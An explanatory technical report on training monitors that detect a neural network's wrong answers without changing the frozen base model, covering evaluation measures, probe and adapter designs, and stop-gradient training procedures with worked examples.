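# Training error-detecting monitors for neural networks without modifying the base model

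## Base models, monitors and how error detection is measured

A neural network classifier answers every input, and some of its answers are wrong. Error detection is the attempt to find those wrong answers while the network is in use, when the true answers are unknown. Usually, one network, the base model, does the task, such as naming the object in a photograph, picking a diagnosis from a list, or writing a reply. A second component, the monitor, scores how likely the base model's answer is to be wrong. When the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm. A person then checks the case, the system withholds the answer (abstains), or another component tries to correct it.

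The base model is often already finished when someone decides it needs a monitor. Retraining it would cost money and might change answers that people rely on, so the developers train only the monitor and leave the base model's weights unchanged.

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, has a compact notation for this setting. The classifier turns an image $x$ into ten numbers, one per class, and its answer $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class with the largest number. The error label is

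$$e(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x) \neq y\},$$

which is 1 if the answer differs from the true class $y$ and 0 if it matches. The monitor supplies a score $s(x)$, higher for answers more likely to be wrong. The system accepts the answer when $s(x) \leq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold, and abstains otherwise. Note that the error label belongs to one particular base model. A different classifier gets different images wrong, so its monitor has different things to learn.

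### Weights, activations and gradients

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, uses its weights to compute weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the inner layers compute are called activations, and they change with the input. The last layer's outputs, before any conversion to probabilities, are called logits.

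Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is on the training examples. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 for the true class gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight alone were increased slightly. A training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many thousands of times.

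Backpropagation computes the gradient. It starts at the loss and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to multiply at each layer by how strongly that layer's output responds to its input, so that one backward pass yields the gradient for all the weights. The pass follows every connection that led to the loss. If a monitor reads the base model's activations and the developers compute a loss on the monitor's score, backpropagation therefore runs through the monitor and into the base model, and the next training step changes both unless the developers prevent it.

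### The baseline: maximum class probability

A classifier already produces something that looks like a confidence. The softmax function converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The maximum class probability is the largest probability the model assigns to any class, which is the probability of its chosen answer. One minus this probability is the simplest alarm score, and it needs no extra training. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline for error detection in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) still describes it as a popular choice.

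But the probability tends to be high even when the prediction is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It misclassified 4.96% of the test images, with a mean probability of 80% on those errors. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave a mean probability of 91% for its predictions on random noise. The exponential in the softmax is part of the reason. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top class gets a probability of 0.84, and raising the 4 to a 6 increases that probability to 0.98.

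Another part lies in the training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, pointed out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its probabilities further, and large networks have the capacity to do this. In one run with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, a hundred classes), the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test images got worse, meaning the probabilities became less trustworthy. They reported that network size and weak regularization (too little restraint on the weights) went along with the problem, but did not claim to have shown the cause.

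The rate of errors among high-confidence answers varies a lot between current models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) counted the errors among answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.90. JEV 1.13 got 15 of 877 such answers wrong (1.7%), compared with 110 of 1,017 (10.8%) for Solar Decide.

The baseline is still useful. The threshold can be set anywhere, so an alarm only requires that wrong answers tend to get lower probabilities than right ones, and in practice they do. The measures below quantify how reliably this happens.

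### Ten thousand answers and one threshold

In a hypothetical example, a base model has given 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong. A monitor with a fixed threshold catches 80% of the errors and also flags 10% of the correct answers.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alarm | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of errors that trigger an alarm, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of correct answers that trigger one, here 950 of 9,500, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms raised on actual errors, here 400 of 1,350, or about 30%. A reviewer checking the alarms would therefore find that about seven in ten were raised on correct answers, even though the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate look fairly good.

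The reason is that correct answers outnumber errors nineteen to one. Keep the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate fixed and let the base model err on 20% of inputs, and precision rises to 67%. At an error rate of 1% it drops to about 7%. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not move in this exercise, because each looks only at errors or only at correct answers. (In reality they may move somewhat, since a better base model can leave behind errors that are harder to spot.)

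Plain accuracy is a poor measure for a monitor. A monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 95% of these answers correctly, compared with 89.5% for the monitor in the table.

If the system abstains on every alarm, it gives 8,650 answers, 100 of them wrong. The error rate falls from 5% to about 1.2%, and coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, is 86.5%. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much harm an error does and on what happens to the 950 correct answers now in the reviewers' queue.

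### Measures that cover every threshold

Changing the threshold changes the monitor's table. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold (the ROC curve) and measure the area under the curve (the AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. If the monitor in the example could output only "alarm" or "no alarm", its AUROC would be 0.85. AUROC does not depend directly on the error rate, for the same reason that recall does not.

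Because of this independence, a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds. The area under it, with errors as the positive class, is often called AUPR-Error, and a monitor that scores at random gets an AUPR-Error roughly equal to the error rate. The results below are for the maximum class probability in four of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests. IMDB is a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

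| Data | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR-Error | AUPR-Error by chance | Mean probability on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.017 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 80% |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 66% |

Error detection has a lower AUROC on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 but a much higher AUPR-Error, mostly because the base model gets a fifth of its CIFAR-100 answers wrong, so an alarm is more likely to flag a real error. Readers can therefore learn very little from an AUPR-Error reported without the error rate.

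These classifiers are ten years old. On the medical questions from 2026, the probability of the chosen option had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.90 for six decision models, which select from given options. Language models that write out an answer instead produce a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 for the token log-probability, but only after averaging it over the tokens of the answer itself. A small trained classifier on the model's final layer did better.

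Rounding can distort the results of even this simple baseline. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, noticed that very confident probabilities round to exactly 1, so no threshold can separate them. On CIFAR-10, with an image classifier that was almost 99% accurate, the baseline's AUROC was 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.86 in the standard 32-bit format and 0.69 in 16-bit. A trained monitor may therefore beat the 32-bit figure only because rounding lowered it.

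### Calibration

AUROC concerns the order of the scores and ignores their size. Calibration concerns the size. Of 100 answers with a probability of 0.8, Guo and colleagues explain, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

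A monitor can have good calibration without good error detection, or the reverse. In the 10,000-answer example, a monitor that gave every answer a 5% chance of being wrong would have a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports the opposite case. The probabilities from a model named Microsoft-Decision-1 separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.811 but had a calibration error of 0.331. In the same study, a model named Laya gave its chosen answers a mean probability of 0.716, but 9.6% of them were right.

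Rescaling the scores afterwards can repair calibration. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, note that this generally keeps the order of the examples, so it does not help to separate errors from correct answers. Calibration also depends on the error rate. A score that matches the frequency of errors in one hospital will be too low in another where more answers are wrong, even if the ranking is just as good.

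### Risk and coverage

For a system that abstains, the natural picture is the risk–coverage curve. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers (the 1.2% above). In the notation of *ShiftGuard*, for $N$ examples with scores $s_i$ and error labels $e_i$,

$$\hat{C}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{s_i \leq \tau\}, \qquad \hat{R}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\leq\tau} e_i}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{s_i \leq \tau\}}.$$

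Here $\hat{C}$ is coverage and $\hat{R}$ is selective risk, which is undefined when the system accepts nothing. Varying $\tau$ traces the curve, and a lower curve is better. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses the same construction for language models. At full coverage the curve ends at the base model's own error rate, so it depends on how accurate the base model is. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) preferred AUROC for this reason in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. A voting ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so it may get a lower curve without being any better at detecting its errors.

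Jaeger and colleagues warned of the opposite problem, that a method may raise its AUROC by making the base model worse if the added errors are easy to detect. They recommended the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which depends on both accuracy and ranking. Much of this dispute goes away when the base model is frozen, because every monitor is then tested on the same errors, and a higher AUROC on the same test set means a better ranking.

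The AURC has a defect of its own. At low coverage there are few accepted answers, so one error among the ten most trusted gives a selective risk of 10%, and a handful of confident mistakes can decide the total. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, a group that includes Jaeger, found a case on CIFAR-10 where the AURC favoured the method with both the lower accuracy and the poorer ranking. The images behind the decisive mistakes were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Their replacement, the AUGRC, averages over all coverage levels the share of *all* inputs that are both wrong and accepted. With $a$ for the base model's accuracy it works out as

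$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

For a base model that is 95% accurate and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.85, this gives 0.0084. A random monitor would get 0.025 and a perfect one 0.00125.

The ranking of methods depends on the measure used. In 2022 Jaeger and colleagues compared methods by AURC over a range of data sets and image distortions. No method beat the softmax baseline throughout, including ConfidNet, a network trained to estimate the probability of the true class. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scoring methods by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six data sets. The 2022 result is still a good reason to test a trained monitor on more than one data set against the softmax score, which the base model already provides.

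### Wrong answers, unfamiliar inputs and misuse

Much of the literature on monitors is about detecting inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, rather than errors. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traffic-sign network trained on pictures from Nevada and then shown a billboard with an elephant on it. Any answer the network could give would be wrong, so the unfamiliar input also leads to an error. But a European stop sign is unfamiliar too, and the network may well classify it correctly.

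*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes two ways in which detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting errors. A good detector of unfamiliar inputs rejects unfamiliar images that the base model would have classified correctly, and it accepts misclassified images that resemble the training data. The second mistake is the dangerous one, because the monitor lets a wrong answer through. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many of these detectors measure whether the base model's activations are atypical or its prediction is unconfident, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar input can produce ordinary activations and a confident prediction.

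Misuse detection concerns what a person is trying to do with the model. If someone asks a language model how to make a nerve agent and it replies with a working recipe, the answer is correct and the question is in everyday English, so neither an error detector nor a detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag the exchange. A misuse monitor should flag it, and learning to do so requires training labels that record harm, which error labels do not.

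## What it means to leave the base model unchanged

Under the independence constraint, training and running the monitor must not affect the base model's weights or answers. A design can satisfy one part of this constraint and violate another, so it helps to split the constraint into four requirements.

1. The stored weights do not change. The file that holds them is the same, number for number, as if nobody had built a monitor.
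2. The answers do not change while the monitor runs. For the same input (and the same random draws, if the model samples its output) the base model gives the same answer with the monitor attached as without it. The system around it may still withhold that answer or pass it to a reviewer.
3. The monitor's loss sends no gradient into the base model. More exactly, no weight that helps to compute the base model's answers moves in order to lower the monitor's loss. A gradient may pass through a frozen layer on its way to a trainable weight elsewhere.
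4. The monitor's verdicts do not return later as training data or rewards for the base model.

Gradients cannot change frozen weights, but developers sometimes train a monitor while the base model is still learning its own task. The base model's weights then change at every step, and only blocking the monitor's gradient ensures that they change as they would have without the monitor. The requirement on gradients also rules out leaving the stored weights alone but inserting new weights between them and training those on the monitor's loss.

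### Five designs

| Design | Stored weights unchanged | Answers unchanged | No gradient from the monitor | No verdicts in later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on a finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter that is always active | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adapter switched on after the answer | Yes | Yes, if the monitor's text stays out of the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicated encoder, tuned for the monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
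| Alarms that select the next fine-tuning set | No | No | Yes | No |

The linear probe is the simplest case. The developers run the finished base model on many inputs, record the activations $h$ of one layer, and fit a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that the score

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only $w$ and $b$ learn, and the base model computes the same activations whether or not anyone reads them.

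An adapter (LoRA) adds a low-rank matrix to a layer's weight matrix. The original matrix stays in storage, but the layer now computes with the sum of the two. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built monitors that flag invented names, dates and citations while a language model is writing. One version was a linear probe. A stronger version also had adapters in all the layers before the probe, trained together with it. The same pass through the network produces both the monitor's score and the model's next word, so adapters trained for the score also affect the words. To limit the damage, the training loss had a second term:

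$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is either the ordinary next-word loss or a penalty on the distance between the adapted model's word probabilities and the original's. Obeso and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero for the linear probe, because it can't change the model, and mostly used 0.01 for the adapters. This regularization keeps the changes small but doesn't guarantee zero change, so the design breaks the requirements on answers and gradients even though the original weights are intact.

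The same trained adapters would meet both requirements if the original model wrote its answer first and the adapted version read it afterwards. This requires a second pass over the text. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the extra computation with an adapter that switches on only after the answer is complete. The paper proves that all internal states before the switch are identical to the base model's, so the answer is too. If the conversation continues, the base model has to work from its own stored results, and the developers have to keep the monitor's question and verdict out of the conversation. Otherwise the base model would read them as part of its prompt, and its next answer could be different.

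With a duplicated encoder, the developers copy the base model's early layers and train the copy on the monitor's loss. The original model alone still produces every answer, so all four requirements hold. The extra layers take memory to store and compute to run. Training also moves the copy's activations away from the base model's, so the monitor becomes a separate network, initialized from the base model's weights, that has to use error labels to learn where the base model goes wrong.

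The last design starts as an ordinary linear probe. After some months, the developers collect the inputs that raised an alarm, have people label them, and fine-tune the base model on them. No gradient from the monitor's loss reaches the base model, but the monitor still affects the next version's weights and answers because its alarms selected the fine-tuning data.

This can make the monitor worse in two ways. In the earlier example, 500 of the 10,000 answers were errors, and the monitor caught 400 of them. Suppose that fine-tuning repairs 300 of those 400 and none of the 100 it missed, and that the monitor's scores stay the same. The monitor now catches 100 of the 200 remaining errors, so its recall drops from 80% to 50%. In practice, the scores will change too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a language model shifted its activations enough to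 degrade probes trained before the update. Probes retrained on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was still there, but the old probes were reading it in the wrong direction. Those probes detected things like private data and refusals, not errors, but an error probe reads activations in the same way, so its developers should expect to retrain it after every update.

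Fine-tuning the base model on flagged errors can still be a good idea, since people often look for errors in order to fix them. Fine-tuning produces a new base model, so both its accuracy and its monitor need testing again.

### Networks that bet on another network's answers

Training one network to judge another has an early source in research on consciousness. Psychologists had asked people to bet on their own decisions, on the theory that someone who bets well must be aware of what the decision rests on. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, built a neural version. A first-order network recognised digits from the seven segments of a digital-watch display, using 100 hidden units (units in an inner layer) and ten outputs. A second-order network took the activations of those 100 units as input and had 100 hidden units and two outputs, for a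 high and a low wager. It was trained to wager high when the first network's answer was right and low when it was wrong. In this report's terms, the first-order network is a base model, the second-order network is a monitor, and a low wager is an alarm.

Both networks learned at the same time, over 200 passes through the digits. At first, the first-order network got most digits wrong and the second-order network mainly placed low wagers. The second-order network's performance fell to chance around the fortieth pass, when the first-order network got half the digits right, then rose again as the second-order network shifted to high wagers. A network that had learned only the current error rate would produce a similar curve, so this is weak evidence that the second-order network could tell individual errors from correct answers.

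Cleeremans and colleagues described the second-order network as "wholly independent from the causal chain" of the first. They did not say whether they kept the wagering error from flowing back into the first-order network, so it is unclear whether their design met the requirement on gradients.

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, followed with three simulations of experiments on people, wired in different ways.

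| Simulation | What the second-order network reads | What learns, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Blindsight (seeing without awareness) | Differences between the first-order network's input and output | Both networks together, before the test |
| Artificial grammar | The same differences | The second-order network first; its weights then stay frozen while the first-order network learns the grammar |
| Gambling with four card decks | The first-order network's hidden units | Both networks together, during the task |

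In the blindsight and grammar simulations, the first-order network had to reproduce its input at its output. A layer of comparator units with fixed weights computed the difference between the input and the output, and the second-order network learned only how to turn these differences into a wager. For the grammar task, it learned this on random patterns. Pasquali and colleagues then reset the first-order network to its starting weights, froze the second-order network, and trained the first-order network on strings of letters that followed the grammar. The monitor was thus finished before the base model, which reverses the usual order of two-stage training. This procedure keeps the wagering error out of the base model because the reset erased any effect it had had on the weights earlier.

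The frozen monitor worked to some extent on this new material. After a short training phase, the first-order network got 72% of the strings right, and the second-order network wagered low on 70% of the errors and 49% of the correct answers. After a long phase, the first-order network got 98% right, and the second-order network wagered low on 75% of the errors and 35% of the correct answers. The paper describes the second result as above chance because 65% of the wagers were advantageous, but always wagering high would have been advantageous 98% of the time.

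The gambling simulation comes closer to joint training. Both networks updated all their connections during the task, although changing the second-order network's learning rate did not affect the first-order network.

In *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2009) explain that the comparators work independently of the first-order task and of the quality of the first-order network's representations. "Independent" here means that a comparator only subtracts one pattern from another, whatever the patterns represent, and not that a gradient is blocked. The idea doesn't carry over directly to an image classifier, because its output is a class, which cannot be subtracted from a photograph.

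The hidden-unit design has lasted longer. In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) propose second-order networks that each read one layer of a perception network and output the probability that the layer's representation is correct. They suggest supervised training where the truth is sometimes available, but also mention methods that train the second-order and perception networks jointly. Whether a design leaves the base model unchanged therefore depends on which networks learn and from which loss, not just on how they are connected.

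### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, were much more explicit about this. They wanted to know how useful each layer of an image classifier is for telling the classes apart. At layer $k$, with activations $h_k$, they trained a small classifier

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

to predict the true class of the image. Only $W$ and $b$ learned. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take measurements without influencing it. To guarantee this they blocked the gradient with a stop-gradient operation or managed the probe's weights separately from the model's. In their diagrams they marked each probe's connection with the symbol for a diode, an electrical component that lets current through in one direction only. Activations pass from the model to the probe, and no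 gradient passes back.

"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" first applies probes to a ResNet-50 that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The probes' error rate on validation images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The paper also probes an Inception v3 network at several points during two weeks of training. The network's weights were still changing, but only because of its own loss, since no gradients from the probes reached them.

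These probes predicted each image's class, not whether the base model had misclassified the image. Alain and Bengio noted that a probe can fit other labels just as well. Replacing the class with the error label gives the linear monitor described above.

### Reasons for the constraint

A monitor is hard to trust if its loss shapes the base model, because a high AUROC could then mean that the base model had come to make errors that are easier to detect. Jaeger and colleagues warned about this. Alain and Bengio made the same distinction when they considered training a model so that some of its layers would be *less* useful to linear classifiers. They remarked that the probes would then no longer be non-invasive.

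The other reasons are more practical. If a hospital has tested a classifier on thousands of scans, the measured accuracy still applies after it adds a linear probe, because every answer is the same as before. With an always-active adapter it would have to repeat the test. The hospital can also remove the probe, or replace it with a better one, without affecting the answers. (An always-active adapter is removable too, but the answers change again when it goes.)

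Leaving the base model unchanged also lets people monitor models that they cannot retrain because they lack the money, the training data or the permission. A probe still requires access to the model's activations. If a company offers its model only through an interface that returns answers, outsiders have to work with those answers, perhaps using a separate network.

Finally, freezing the model makes experiments faster. Its activations for a given image never change, so Alain and Bengio could compute them once and save them to disk. Training probes on the saved activations ran at about 6,000 images a second, compared with about 100 when the ResNet-50 had to process each image again.

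### What the monitor gives up

A monitor that reads only frozen activations is limited to what the base model already computes. Alain and Bengio describe the limit with the data processing inequality. If the input $X$ determines the activations $H$, and the score $S$ depends on $X$ only through $H$, then

$$I(X;S) \leq I(X;H),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose two photographs produce identical activations at the layer that the probe reads. The probe must give them the same score, even if the base model's answer is right for one and wrong for the other. If an earlier layer has discarded the detail that distinguishes them, no further training of the probe will bring it back.

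Information can also be present but hard to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the bytes in its image file. The bytes contain more information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph. Similarly, deeper layers contain no more information than earlier ones, but a linear probe can identify the class more easily from them because training pushes the last layer to separate the classes. Training does not push any layer to separate right answers from wrong ones, so errors may be harder for a linear probe to detect. If the base model is frozen, developers can choose another layer or a more complex monitor, but they cannot change what the base model computes to make errors easier to detect.

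Leaving the base model unchanged may make a monitor slightly worse at detecting errors. On Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.87 for the linear probe and 0.90 for the version with always-active adapters, which can change the model's answers. Part of this difference may come from the adapters' many additional trainable weights rather than from their freedom to change the answers. Greenewald and colleagues found that adapters switched on late sometimes need a higher rank, meaning more trainable weights, to perform well. They suggest this is because an ordinary adapter can adjust how the model represents the earlier text to suit the task, while a late one has to use the base model's representation.

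Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) also used late adapters as monitors in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They acknowledge that adapting the model while it generates text might work better, but they did not test this. A duplicated encoder avoids the limit entirely because it processes the input itself and can learn features that the base model never computes.

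### Independent training and independent errors

None of the four requirements restricts which inputs the monitor gets wrong, so a monitor can meet the independence constraint and still fail on the same inputs that mislead the base model. The constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are statistically independent. Two components make statistically independent errors if one failing on an input doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it too.

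The softmax baseline is the clearest example of a monitor that can fail together with the base model. It has no weights of its own, so it cannot alter the base model, but it computes its alarm score from the same logits that determine the answer. When something in a photograph produces a large logit for the wrong class, that logit makes the answer wrong and keeps the alarm score low.

A separate network can also have this problem. Suppose the monitor is a second classifier, trained separately, that raises an alarm whenever it disagrees with the base model. Each classifier gets 5% of 10,000 images wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 25 images, so at most about 25 errors would pass without an alarm. If instead they gave the same wrong answer on 200 images, perhaps because the same kinds of picture were rare in their training data, 200 errors would pass.

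Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors to predict whether a hint in the prompt had changed a language model's answer. They then reworded the prompts and picked out the cases where this changed the correct prediction. On the original wording of these cases, every predictor they tried did worse than on the rest, and a simple score based on the model's answer probabilities lost up to 0.275 in AUROC. The monitors predicted the effect of a hint, not an error, so the result doesn't directly measure whether monitor and base model make the same mistakes. It does suggest that monitors tend to fail where the model's behaviour is unstable, even when training them leaves the model unchanged, as it did here.

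## How the monitor's gradient is stopped

The chain rule shows how a monitor's loss reaches the base model's weights and where the training code can cut the connection.

### The chain rule

The first part of the base model computes the activations $h = f(x;\theta)$ from the input $x$, and the second part computes the answer $\hat{y}$ from $h$. The monitor also takes $h$ as input and outputs a score $m = g(h;\varphi)$. Here $\theta$ denotes the base model's weights and $\varphi$ the monitor's. The monitor's loss $L_M$ compares $m$ with a target $t$, such as the error label.

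A small change in $\theta$ changes $h$, which changes $m$, which changes $L_M$. The chain rule multiplies these three effects:

$$\frac{\partial L_M}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_M}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

The gradient for the monitor's own weights is shorter:

$$\frac{\partial L_M}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial L_M}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial \varphi}.$$

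Stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$ here and called "detach" in some software, passes a value forward unchanged, but the software treats its derivative as zero. If the monitor computes $m = g(\mathrm{sg}(h);\varphi)$, the first product gets one more factor:

$$\frac{\partial L_M}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_M}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial\, \mathrm{sg}(h)}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{sg}(h)}{\partial h}}_{=\,0}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} = 0.$$

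The gradient for $\varphi$ doesn't contain this factor, so the monitor still learns. The software sets the factor to zero by convention, even though a change in $h$ would change the monitor's score.

A monitor that reads several layers has one such product for each layer, so the developers have to detach the activations from every layer. If the target $t$ depends on the base model's answer, the gradient can also reach $\theta$ through $t$, which adds the term $\frac{\partial L_M}{\partial t}\cdot\frac{\partial t}{\partial \theta}$. An error label of 0 or 1 adds nothing, because it stays constant until the answer switches between right and wrong and so has no useful derivative. A target that measures the size of the error changes smoothly with $\theta$, so the developers have to detach it as well.

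### A worked example

Take a network with one weight in each part: $h = wx$, the answer is $vh$ and the monitor's score is $uh$. Let $x = 1$, $w = 1$, $v = 2$ and $u = 2$, and let the correct answer be 3. The activation is then 1 and the answer is 2, so the squared error is 1. The monitor's job is to predict this squared error, and its prediction of 2 is too high by 1. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{task}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(vh-3)^2, \qquad L_M = \tfrac{1}{2}(uh-t)^2, \qquad t = (vh-3)^2.$$

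Three gradients can reach $w$. The task loss contributes $(vh-3)\,v\,x = (-1)(2)(1) = -2$. This gradient is negative, so a training step raises $w$ and moves the answer from 2 towards 3.

The monitor's loss contributes $(uh-t)\,u\,x = (1)(2)(1) = +2$ to the gradient with respect to $w$, through $h$. The monitor's prediction is too high, and lowering $w$ would reduce it. Under joint training the two gradients sum to zero, so $w$ does not change even though the answer is wrong.

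If the target is also attached, the monitor's loss adds a further $-(uh-t)\cdot 2(vh-3)\,v\,x = (-1)(-2)(2)(1) = +4$ to the gradient for $w$. A descent step on this term lowers $w$, which makes the answer worse. The monitor's loss falls because the squared error rises from 1 towards the predicted 2.

With a step size of 0.01, the possible combinations give:

| What the code detaches | Task | Through $h$ | Through the target | Total gradient on $w$ | New $w$ | Answer, with $v$ still 2 |
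|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | +2 | +4 | +4 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| Only the target | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Only $h$ | −2 | 0 | +4 | +2 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| Both | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1.02 | 2.04 |

Detaching only $h$ is an easy mistake. The target stays attached, and here it still pushes the answer the wrong way. It also affects $v$, which the monitor doesn't read. The task gradient on $v$ is −1, and the attached target adds +2. The gradient on the monitor's weight $u$ is +1 in all four rows, so the mistake doesn't show up in the monitor's own learning.

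This example uses numbers chosen to make the two gradients cancel. In a real network with millions of weights, the gradients may point in partly the same direction, and joint training can then help the base model as well as harm it.

### Three procedures

Two-stage training on stored activations avoids the problem by finishing the base model first:

```
put the base model in evaluation mode
with gradient recording off:
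    for each (x, y) in the monitor's data:
        h = f(x; θ)
        save h and e = [answer(h) ≠ y]

for each saved (h, e):
    loss = cross_entropy(g(h; φ), e)
    update φ
```

The saved activations are plain numbers in a file, with no record of the weights that produced them, so backpropagation cannot reach those weights. The developers need storage for the activations, and the monitor can be trained only on the versions of each input that they saved.

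Developers can store the base model's answers instead of its activations. *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking* describes this approach for DiffDock-L, a model that predicts how a small molecule sits in a protein. Once trained, DiffDock-L generates positions for every training example. A position counts as correct if the root-mean-square distance between its atoms and the true ones is less than 2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A separate confidence model then learns to tell correct positions from incorrect ones.

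The second procedure keeps the base model in the training loop but freezes it:

```
put the base model in evaluation mode
mark θ as needing no gradient
give the optimizer only φ

for each (x, y):
    h = f(x; θ)
    loss = cross_entropy(g(h; φ), [answer(h) ≠ y])
    update φ
```

The optimizer changes only the weights on its list, so leaving $\theta$ off the list keeps $\theta$ fixed. The software may still compute unused gradients for $\theta$, and marking $\theta$ as needing no gradient avoids this. *Autograd mechanics*, a page in the manual for the neural-network library PyTorch, combines both steps in its example of training a new last layer on a frozen image classifier.

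This procedure is slower than reading activations from disk, but the base model can process a new random crop of an image, or generate a new answer, at every training step. *Design of peptides with noncanonical amino acids using flow matching* reports a confidence model trained this way. The main model stays frozen and generates candidate structures in ten steps, and a smaller network learns to predict how accurate the structures are.

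In the third procedure the base model is still learning its own task:

```
give the optimizer θ and φ

for each (x, y):
    h = f(x; θ)
    task_loss = L(answer(h), y)
    t = detach(error(answer(h), y))
    monitor_loss = L_M(g(detach(h); φ), t)
    backpropagate task_loss + monitor_loss
    update θ and φ
```

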